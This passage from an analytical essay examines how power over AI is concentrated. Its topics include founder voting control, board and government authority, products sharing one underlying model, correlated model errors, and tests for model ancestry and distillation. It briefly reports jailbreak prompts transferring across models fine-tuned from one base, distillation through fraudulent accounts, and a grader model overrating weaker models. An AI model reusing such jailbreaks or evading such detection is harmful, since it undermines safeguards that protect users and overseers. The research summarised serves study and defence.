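Musk's Banzhaf index was therefore 100% and everyone else's was zero. Before the filing, a group of investors had calculated that the arrangement would give Musk 79% control with 42% of the equity, according to Fortune (2026). The exact percentage hardly matters, since anything above half is enough to win an ordinary vote. Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so in practice he would have to agree to his own removal.

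The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta too. Such arrangements protect founders from shareholders who want quick profits, but also stop those shareholders from overruling a founder who is making a mistake.

Anthropic's version has a much narrower margin but the same effect. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own. The share has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. Public shareholders have the other 49.9%, but their index is zero as long as the founders agree. The structure took effect with the listing, which Anthropic priced at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026).

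If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the Class F share follows the way the public's votes split, which gives public shareholders back some influence. The seven founders always produce a majority if they all vote yes or no, but if one left, the remaining six could split evenly. That would happen in 20 of 64 cases if each were equally likely to vote either way, though founders who have worked together for years will probably agree more often. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

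### Boards that can say no

The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Shareholders elect the other three directors, so the founders' votes decide who they are.

If directors voted with whoever appointed them, the trust's four appointees would win every board vote, but only with all four seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of those seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors on each side. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so the vacancy transferred the deciding vote from the trust's appointees to one of the founders.

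The trust's independence is also uncertain. The founders helped select the first trustees, who choose their successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and Anthropic's employees to overrule the trust if they act together, but not separately. Employees have a separate class of shares that carries votes on only a few matters.

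Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, and about a third of the seats will be up for election at a time. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that companies once used boards with staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace most of the directors at once. The trust will still elect a majority, so its influence should grow as the founders leave.

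OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns only 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft, but can appoint and remove every director. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that criticised OpenAI's original restructuring plan, points out that only the right to appoint is exclusive. Others may also be able to dismiss a director, but the foundation would choose the replacement.

A foundation can hardly act as a check on a company if the same people run both. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found that the boards of OpenAI's foundation and company were practically identical in 2025. The exception was Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Even with these two exceptions, an analyst has good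 reason to count the foundation and the company as one party.

OpenAI's history is the best evidence that a formal right to decide may not be enough to control a company. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, as it was entitled to do. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote, but the employees could threaten to leave, Microsoft could threaten to withdraw support, and OpenAI could not easily replace either. A Banzhaf index for that board would have missed their influence because it measures only voting power.

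Releasing a model is a more routine decision, and the rules for it are vague. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to leave such a decision to its board.

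### What governments can already order

The safety committee's authority comes partly from the state of California, which owns no part of OpenAI. The California Attorney General (2025) made that authority a condition of not opposing the company's restructuring. Under the same agreement, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

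Other authorities have used existing law to block or restrict AI companies. For example, a US Commerce Department order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models. Export rules can also prevent sales. The ties that Cen and colleagues collected include a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, provided that Nvidia could get permission to sell them in China.

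Some of these authorities have little to do with national security. xAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all its temporary power turbines by July 2027. A court in Munich held OpenAI liable for copyright infringement in the training and output of two of its models. Britain's competition authority has given Google a special status in search, which covers its AI search features and lets the authority consider stricter rules. A count of national governments alone would miss the Mississippi regulator and the Munich court.

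Courts can also limit governments. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the US Department of War had acted unlawfully and in retaliation when it gave Anthropic a supply-chain designation, which can shut a company out of defence work. A legal power is therefore less certain than a majority of votes, because the company can challenge its use. However, a challenge may take months, and the Commerce Department's order took effect within hours.

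All these measures stop or restrict something, and none of them requires a company to train a particular model, hand over its weights or change its answers to suit an official. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a general power to shut models down, but in July 2026 it was still a bill. Analysts should list such proposals separately from the powers governments have now, and date each entry, since a vote in a legislature could turn a proposal into law.

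## Are different AI products the same model underneath?

Two products can run on the same model even if their makers have no shareholders or directors in common. A table of market shares would list them as competitors, just as Bitcoin's block tags identified AntPool and Poolin as separate mining pools when both sent out the same block template.

### How products come to share a model

Many applications have no model of their own. They send each request to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and display the answer. The provider can change, restrict or switch off the model for all of its customers' applications at once.

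Other companies download published weights and train the model further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the launch material presented it as a new Cursor model and did not mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) notes that Cursor also depends on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with which it competes. Composer reduces that dependence without making Cursor equally dependent on Moonshot, which cannot recall weights it has already published.

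Flaws in the original model can survive fine-tuning, however. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes a test of five models fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 model for different tasks. Prompts designed to defeat the safeguards of one also worked on the others, with what the paper calls moderate but consistent success. The original developer can publish a repaired version, but each company that built on the old one would have to adopt it and repeat its own fine-tuning.

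Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It also accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The number of exchanges does not measure how much of the three companies' progress came from Claude. If the accusation is right, Composer 2 may have learned indirectly from Claude through Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic can block accounts to prevent further copying, but it cannot switch off a model already trained on Claude's answers.

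| What the products share | Who can change or stop all of them at once | What the products keep if that source disappears |
|---|---|---|
| One provider's service | The provider | Nothing, until they switch to another model |
| One set of published weights | Nobody, if each company runs its own copy | The model and its inherited flaws |
| One teacher model | Nobody | Their own models, with any mistakes learned from the teacher |

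Suppose ten coding assistants each have 10% of a market. Five call model X through its provider, three run their own fine-tuned copies of an open model Y, and two run models distilled from X. Counting by brand gives an HHI of 1,000. If we instead count by who can switch the products off, X's provider controls 50% of the market and five companies control 10% each, so the HHI is 3,000. A flaw in X could reach as many as seven products, and a flaw in Y could reach the other three, so the HHI for inherited flaws could be as high as 5,800.

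### When a shared provider fails

Outages can reveal these dependencies. On 13 January 2026, a configuration error during a model update disrupted GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, for 46 minutes. GitHub (2026) reported that the error rate averaged 18% and peaked at 100%. The failure affected Copilot Chat, the VS Code and JetBrains programming tools, and other products that depend on Copilot. GitHub reversed the update, but full recovery took another 35 minutes because OpenAI, one of its suppliers, was also having problems.

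On 31 August, a fault at an unnamed supplier caused errors in OpenAI models across Copilot, including GPT-5.4 and the GPT-5.6 family. Other companies' models kept working, according to GitHub's *Elevated rate of errors for OpenAI models provided by Copilot* (2026). A customer who counted each OpenAI model as a separate backup would have overestimated the number of backups in Copilot.

The harm is much smaller when an application has alternatives ready. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) describes a fault on 29 July in which the failure rate peaked at 21% for Anthropic's Fable 5 but averaged only 0.006% across all Copilot requests. Nine days earlier, when a supplier returned errors for GPT-5.3 Codex, GitHub automatically sent some of the traffic elsewhere.

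Two providers can also fail on the same day without sharing a fault. On 29 September, errors began at 14:00 UTC in Claude's website, apps and API, and in the agent products Claude Code and Cowork. Most had recovered by 14:59, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). McNeal's *Is ChatGPT down for you?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT, Codex coding agent and API began to fail at about 18:00 UTC. The three-hour gap makes a common cause less likely, though an analyst with only daily records might suspect one. An application able to switch between the two providers could probably have kept running through most of both outages.

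### One decision or ten?

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or very similar ones. Suppose ten employers each interview a quarter of their applicants. If they judge independently, an applicant with average prospects has a 0.75¹⁰ chance, or about 6%, of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use one model with the same instructions and job description, they all reach the same decision, so the chance is 75%.

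A shared model can cause harm even when it is good and works as expected. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed firms that choose between their own recruiters and a shared algorithm that is more accurate than any one firm's recruiters. A firm that adopts the algorithm makes better choices, but once its rival adopts it too, both want the same candidates and miss the same good ones. Each firm can have good reason to adopt the algorithm even though the firms together would have hired better people without it.

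*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examined whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made this more likely, but sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. Knowing that two products share an underlying model is therefore not enough to predict how similarly they will treat someone.

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes people more likely to be excluded everywhere, although it acknowledges that several equally good algorithms provide more information than one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. One reason for doubt is that if ten employers have ten vacancies, ten people get jobs whichever algorithm they use.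 This is a good answer to the fear that monoculture reduces employment, but it doesn't help a qualified person whom the shared model misjudges, since no other employer will correct the mistake.

### Do separate companies' models make the same mistakes?

Using models from different companies should help if they make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. It compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong, because two good models often agree simply by being right.

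| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford test collection | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on HELM the difference was only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. The number of companies is therefore a poor guide to how many independent opinions a customer can get.

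This also weakens a common form of oversight, in which one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

They then simulated hiring with 20 models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with 0.3% if the firms had judged independently. Five or six independent firms would have excluded about as many people as these 20 did. Some of the shared rejections were probably deserved, since good recruiters would also agree to reject an applicant with none of the required skills. Some firms may also have drawn the same model by chance.

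*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly. If 15 models erred independently and each was right 75% of the time, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

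Researchers can also look for convergence by asking models questions that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Some shared whole phrases, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

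For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found median scores of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, which the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

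The two teams' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models compared time to a river. They accept that this is highly concentrated but point out that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Asking for variety also made the answers more varied, which suggests that the models can produce other ideas but don't by default.

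In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided the difficulty of scoring meaning by asking 105 models for a single word in each of 96 categories, eight times per model. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. People asked to name a tree would probably also favour a few familiar ones, so these figures would be more informative next to people's answers to the same requests.

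### How much agreement is normal?

Models may give the same answer because it is correct, because the question has one plausible wrong answer, or because their developers trained them on the same public text. None of these requires copying or gives one company control over another's model.

A simple example shows how misleading a poor baseline can be. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 75% of questions correctly. If all questions were equally hard, both would be right or both wrong on

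0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of them. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and half are so hard that each has an even chance. Each model still scores 75%, but they now match on all the easy questions and half the hard ones, or 75% in total. The extra 12.5 points come entirely from differences in difficulty.

Looking only at shared errors doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and a model that errs chooses the most plausible one 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Two unrelated models would then agree on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of their shared errors. Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on HELM, which is much closer to 53.5% than to their random baseline of 33%.

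Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two sources with a model from educational testing. The chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

P(correct) = σ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability and *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is. The number *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as an item, which also accounts for tempting wrong answers. They subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and checked whether the remainders still rose and fell together across models. Most of the apparent correlation shrank, and some of it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

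That doesn't prove the models are independent, as a second experiment showed. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations among them looked like noise. The similarity appeared after they added other companies' models. Without those models for comparison, the formula had treated every mistake the OpenAI models shared as a hard question. A baseline therefore needs models with varied origins, or it will hide the similarity the analyst is looking for.

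Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. Analysts therefore have to decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which causes of agreement the baseline should include. A baseline for detecting copying should include ability, difficulty, tempting errors and shared public text, but not shared ancestry. In the Hugging Face data, some similarity remained after adjusting for difficulty, and the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their accuracy or subject strengths. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

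Why the models agree makes no difference to a rejected job applicant. High agreement is enough to show a risk of repeated failure, but showing that one company controls several products requires evidence of how those products get their models.

When two products give the same wrong answers unusually often, it can suggest that they share a model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Even two Llama models known to be related agreed on only 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between text-unicorn and Palmyra. Shared training text and tempting wrong answers are unlikely to explain nearly identical errors on about 3,000 questions when the average pair agreed on 60%. But the answers alone can't show whether the products shared weights, used the same provider's service, or matched for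 some other reason.

### Testing a model's ancestry

Weights are better evidence than answers because training starts from random numbers. Two models trained separately on the same text may give similar answers, but their weights will still show traces of their different starting points. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses these traces to calculate how likely the observed similarity between two models' weights would be if the models had started independently. The method correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models, and it worked even after long fine-tuning. The calculation is valid whatever text the developers used, so shared public data cannot cause a false match.

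Such tests are useful because developers often don't say where a model came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no listed parent model. The tool it describes compares a small sample of a model's weights with samples from known base models. In a trial with 15 models and eight possible parents, it found all 13 true matches and made no false ones in the other 107 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would matter to anyone scanning the nearly three million models on the site.

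A dispute over Huawei's Pangu model shows why these tests need a baseline too. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Readers needed to know that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 and related ones above 0.9 to interpret this figure. Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen.

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of closed models, so they have to compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that checks whether a model's answers match its suspected parent's more often than unrelated models' answers do.

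Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because the student model has its own weights. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) built a baseline by training two groups of small models, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers to the problems. It measured how well a suspect model could predict the teacher's reasoning and compared the result with both groups. The test caught all the distilled models at a false-positive rate of 2%, but with only one teacher.

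The developer of a teacher model can make distillation easier to detect by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 96% to 100% of students from each of four teachers, with a 5% false-positive rate. That false-positive rate is too high for a mass search. If 50 of 1,000 models were distilled from a certain teacher and the test caught them all, it would also flag about 48 of the other 950, so nearly half of the flagged models would be false positives.

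Clean baselines may also be getting harder to find. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that most leading models may already have learned from one another. It therefore compares a suspect model with an earlier version from before the suspected distillation, to isolate what changed. For a closed model, only the developer has that earlier version, so an outside examiner would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to inspect it.

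## Which indicators would track power over AI?

An examiner with a legal right to inspect companies' records would still have to decide what to measure. Market shares are easy to publish, but they don't show what their holders can do to anyone else. An indicator of power over AI should pass five tests:

- It names an action, such as cutting off the supply of new chips, and the share of a resource needed to carry it out.
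- It counts decision-makers, after clustering companies that answer to the same one.
- It takes account of how long customers would need to replace a supplier.
- Outsiders, or at least an independent auditor, can check the data.
- Companies cannot easily change the result while keeping the same power.

A company can easily manipulate a concentration measure by dividing itself into subsidiaries. If a company with 40% of a market splits into four subsidiaries with 10% each, its HHI contribution falls from 1,600 points to 400, though the same executives run all four. Clustering the subsidiaries as one company restores the 1,600 points, but a rigid clustering rule can also fail. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to reports that Cen and colleagues collected. A rule that merged companies only above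 50% ownership would have counted Meta and Scale AI separately. Analysts need evidence of who makes the decisions, such as board rights and contract terms.

In its case against the company Ripple, the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued that the cryptocurrency XRP was centralised, and Ripple argued that it was not. Ovezik and colleagues cite the case as a dispute over concentration in which neither side could point to an accepted way to measure it.

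### The AI Power Disparity Index

The most ambitious proposal for AI, *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025), would track how power shifts among companies, governments, universities and the public. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Because this definition makes power a relationship, the paper rejects a single score for a company's power over everyone and describes each relationship by six dimensions. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic.

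| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | Legal authority over exports |
| Means | How A uses them | An order to Anthropic |
| Scope | What A can affect in B's behaviour | Who may use two of Anthropic's models |
| Degree | How much A changes the chance of each action | Foreign access went from near certain to none |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to influence B | Little effort, some political risk |
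| Cost to B | What it costs B to comply or refuse | Complying meant switching off both models for everyone |

The degree can be written as a difference between two probabilities. For an action *s*,

degree = P(B does *s* if A intervenes) − P(B does *s* if A does not)

In the example it is close to −1, about as strong as influence can be. The loss to B needs more care, because A has more power when B would lose little by complying and a lot by refusing. An index that mixed the two losses could move in the wrong direction.

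Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues suggest possible sources of power for each group. Technology companies have money, data, computing power, models and expertise, which they can use to hire researchers away from universities or to influence legislation. Universities train those researchers, and their power depends on how far companies adopt their priorities. Campaigners can audit AI systems and sue their owners. One candidate metric for a group's ability to influence the political agenda is the number of press releases it issues. The team concedes that this would not capture how far the group determines what the media emphasise. It would also be easy to game, since any group can issue more.

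The team judges that technology companies are gaining power over the other groups, citing falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. Of these, only the investment clearly favours the companies. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could just as well strengthen a university that could not afford them before.

Most of the index remains unbuilt. A handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists ten steps for making a composite index, and Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues concentrate on the first, building a theoretical framework. Someone still has to choose the data, fill the gaps, put everything on a common scale, set weights and test how much the results depend on those choices. The team recommends the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's responses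 and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier for a campaigner to disagree with a well-known company scientist, but it cannot correct an unbalanced panel, so the team would recruit extra people from any group the first round of invitations missed.

The work grows quickly with the number of parties. Four groups have 12 one-way relationships, each with six dimensions, which makes 72 entries. If the index listed ten technology companies separately, which the team considers possible, there would be 13 parties, 156 relationships and 936 entries to keep up to date.

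The proposal's main strength is that it names the action, which few other measures do. But it treats rivals in the technology sector as one party, so the index could not show Google gaining power over Anthropic. Describing power pair by pair also leaves out coalitions. If it took any three of five chip owners acting together to deny a developer the computing power it needs, the degree of influence in every pair would be near zero. The team also counts only power that someone exercises, so a supplier that could refuse customers but never has might score too low.

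### Three views of one investment

In September 2025 ASML announced that it would invest €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral, in return for about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategy advisory committee. A deal like this gives the owner of a chokepoint a reason to favour one developer over others.

Separate concentration indices for each layer of the AI supply chain would not change after ASML's investment in Mistral, because ASML's share of lithography and Mistral's share of model use stay the same. Cen and colleagues include the investment in their network of reported ties, but count it the same as a far smaller one. The AI Power Disparity Index could in principle record that ASML gained a new means of influence over Mistral, and perhaps over Mistral's rivals.

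Indices for each layer have other advantages. Akimitsu publishes the data and code behind them, and argues that they are informative because each layer is a single production step for which users have no substitute. That partly addresses the test about replacement, but it assumes that users have no alternative instead of measuring whether they do. American gallium users, for example, did find other sources when China banned sales to them.

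Network measures are better at finding links that nobody thought to look for, but different measures rank different organisations first. In Cen and colleagues' data, Google has the most ties (1,345) and most often lies on the shortest path between two other organisations. OpenAI comes first by PageRank, which gives more credit for links to well-connected organisations. Nvidia can reach the most organisations in two steps (1,817). In a ranking of suppliers by how far upstream they are, the small chip company Groq came second and Nvidia was not in the top six, although Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. An outsider can check any tie against its source, but about 80% of the ties recorded in a given month have only one source document each.

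### Why one number for the whole stack misleads

A single figure, which policymakers might still want, may be hard to produce. According to Ovezik and colleagues, no known method combines the layers of a blockchain into one index, and AI's layers are at least as varied.

Averaging HHIs across the layers of the AI stack can hide a monopoly in one of them. Suppose five layers each have an HHI of 1,000 and a sixth is a monopoly, with an HHI of 10,000. The average is 2,500, the same as for a market with four equal suppliers, yet one company can halt everything. The average also depends on how finely the analyst divides the stack. If the analyst listed four more layers with an HHI of 1,000, perhaps by separating chatbots from coding assistants, the average would fall to 1,900 without any company losing power.

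Weights could make the monopoly count for more in the result, but people can reasonably disagree about them. In one possible world, chips have an HHI of 9,000 and models have an HHI of 1,000. In another, chips have 5,000 and models have 4,000.

| Weights | Chips 9,000, models 1,000 | Chips 5,000, models 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Chips 20%, models 80% | 2,600 | 4,200 |

Someone worried about a halt in chip supply would prefer the equal weights, or even more weight on chips, while someone worried about who controls what chatbots say would put most of the weight on models. Weights based on spending would almost remove gallium, which is cheap but hard to do without, so they wouldn't be neutral either.

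Reporting only the most concentrated layer avoids having to weight the layers, and it correctly gives the size of the smallest coalition that could halt production. But that number will stay at 1 as long as ASML has no competitor, even if the number of frontier developers falls from seven to two or one cloud company buys all the others. It also doesn't show how soon a halt would cause harm. A report on the whole stack should therefore give the lowest figure for each action alongside the figures for the other layers.

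### A short dashboard

The table proposes nine indicators. Some have no current value because nobody publishes the data.

| Indicator | Action tracked | Formula | Data source | Current value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold index | Withdrawing over half of the world's AI computing power | Fewest decision-makers with more than half, after clustering | Epoch AI's ownership estimates, contracts | 3, range 2–4 (end of 2025) | Many owners are unnamed |
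| Supply-chain threshold index | Halting production of leading-edge chips | Lowest threshold index of any production step | Akimitsu's shares, trade data | 1 (ASML) | Cannot register changes at other steps |
| Replacement time | Making a refusal last | Time until other suppliers restore a chosen fraction of normal output | Construction records, supplier surveys | About 5 years for a US grid connection; no agreed figure for lithography or packaging | Relies on forecasts |
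| Internal–public gap | Keeping a stronger model to oneself | Time since any internal model first matched the best public one, for each ability | Developers' records and tests | Unknown | Only developers have the data |
| Switching cost | Raising prices or worsening terms | (Moving costs + income lost) ÷ yearly spending with the provider | Customer trials | None | Varies by customer |
| Release and shutdown authority | Releasing a model or switching it off | Fewest people who can order it; fewest who can block it | Company rules, drills | OpenAI releases: 1 person can approve, a committee can block | Misses informal pressure |
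| Government vetoes | Ordering a developer to withdraw a model | Number of governments that could each do so under existing law | Statutes, rulings, past orders | At least 1 for Anthropic (June 2026) | Courts may overturn an order |
| Developers near the frontier | Denying customers a comparable model | Developers within a chosen distance of the best score | Public capability tests | At least 2 within three points, 7 within ten (May 2026) | Depends on the distance chosen |
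| Shared-provider exposure | Stopping many products at once | Share of users whose products rely on one provider without a backup | Supplier lists, outage records | None | Applications may not name their suppliers |

The meaning of the threshold indices depends on how long suppliers would take to replace. A single supplier that customers could replace in two weeks has less power than three suppliers that would take five years to replace. Akimitsu reports that a new power line can take four to eight years, and a new mine a decade or more from discovery to first production. Producing more gallium would not require a new mine, because existing alumina plants could add equipment to recover it. One estimate puts the untapped supply from alumina and zinc processing at five times current production. Gallium's HHI is close to that of ASML's machines, but building a rival to ASML would be far harder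 than expanding gallium production.

The switching cost gives a rough estimate of how far a provider could raise its prices. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model. Moving to an equally good rival would cost $200,000 in engineering work and $50,000 in lost income, so its switching cost is 0.25 of its annual spending. If the rival charges the old price, the provider can raise its price by up to 25% before leaving becomes worthwhile for a company that plans one year ahead, or 12.5% for one that plans two years ahead. A trial in which the company moved some of its work would give better figures than a survey, since people may forget how much of their software depends on how one model behaves.

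For both releases and shutdowns, the people who can order the action need to be counted separately from those who can block it, because the desirable numbers differ. If one person alone can release a dangerous model, nobody else can correct that person's mistake, but requiring five people to agree on a shutdown could cause a delay that is worse than an unnecessary shutdown. A company might reasonably require three approvals for a release but let any one of several officers order a shutdown.

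### From chip counts to a range

The compute threshold index concerns the withdrawal of more than half of the world's AI computing power, and it assumes that other owners have no spare capacity. The figure looks simple but can be very uncertain.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had 14.2 million H100 equivalents, or 71% of a total of about 20 million. Google had 5 million and Meta had 2.3 million, which leaves 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined.

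Epoch AI names Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four largest owners, so Oracle must be the smallest of the five. It estimates that Oracle accounted for roughly 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 and 7–8% in 2025. Since Nvidia made only part of the world's AI chips, Oracle's share of all computing power was probably below 8%, or 1.6 million. If so, Microsoft and Amazon had at least 5.3 million between them. Together with Google's 5 million, that is at least 10.3 million, just over half of the total.

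About 21% of the computing power has no named owner after subtracting the shares of the five companies, Chinese companies (about 5%) and SpaceX (about 3%). The table shows how the index changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Result | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimates, with all unnamed owners small | Google, Microsoft and Amazon have at least 51.5% | 3 |
| Google's own chips equal 3.1 million H100s, the low end of Epoch AI's range, instead of 4 million | The same three have at least 49% | 3 or 4 |
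| All the unnamed owners answer to Google | Google has 46%, and adding Microsoft or Amazon passes half | 2 |

Errors in counting chips give the index a range of 3 to 4, and unknown ownership widens it to 2 to 4. Unnamed owners can only lower the index, because their chips are already in the total. Nothing suggests that Google controls all of those chips, but an undisclosed agreement giving it control of 12 of their 21 percentage points would be enough to lower the index to 2.

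Small revisions can also change the result. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put the five companies' combined share at about two thirds instead of 71%. On that figure, Google, Microsoft and Amazon might together have only 47%, and the index could be 4 even with the best estimate for Google's own chips.

The errors in the companies' figures are linked, so an analyst should not simply push every figure to the end of its range. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch estimates, most of its customers also own more. Epoch produces its ranges by running a model many times with different plausible inputs. Its code is public, so someone could calculate the index in each run and report how often it came to 3 and how often to 4. This would still leave out undisclosed links between owners, which have to be found through documents.

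This index also covers only ownership. An analyst worried about who could train the next leading model should calculate a separate index from the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*.

### What would companies have to disclose?

A list of the chips' final owners would narrow the range most, since Epoch AI now has to rely on analysts' estimates. The estimates for AMD, Nvidia's smaller competitor, date mainly from 2024. A list of direct buyers would not be enough, because Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers.

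Securities regulators could require listed chipmakers to report the largest final owners of their chips, and export-control officials could ask for similar information about foreign buyers. Buyers would object that disclosing their purchases would show rivals how fast they are expanding. An auditor could solve much of this problem by collecting the exact holdings and publishing only the index. Readers could then learn that three parties control half of the computing power without learning what any of them bought last quarter. The auditor also wouldn't need the addresses of data centres, which could help a saboteur.

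The auditor would also need to see contracts, since a lender or customer may have a say over chips it doesn't own. Competition authorities already examine such agreements when they review mergers, and a legislature could let them do so regularly. But an American regulator could not force a Chinese cloud company to open its records, so some ownership would remain unknown.

Voluntary disclosure is unlikely to fill the gaps. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked for the hardware used to train the 4,000 most-downloaded models in early May 2026. Among notable laboratories, only Zhipu had documented using Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too, but has not said so in its model documentation. An analyst who relied on published documents would therefore underestimate how many Chinese developers can manage without Nvidia.

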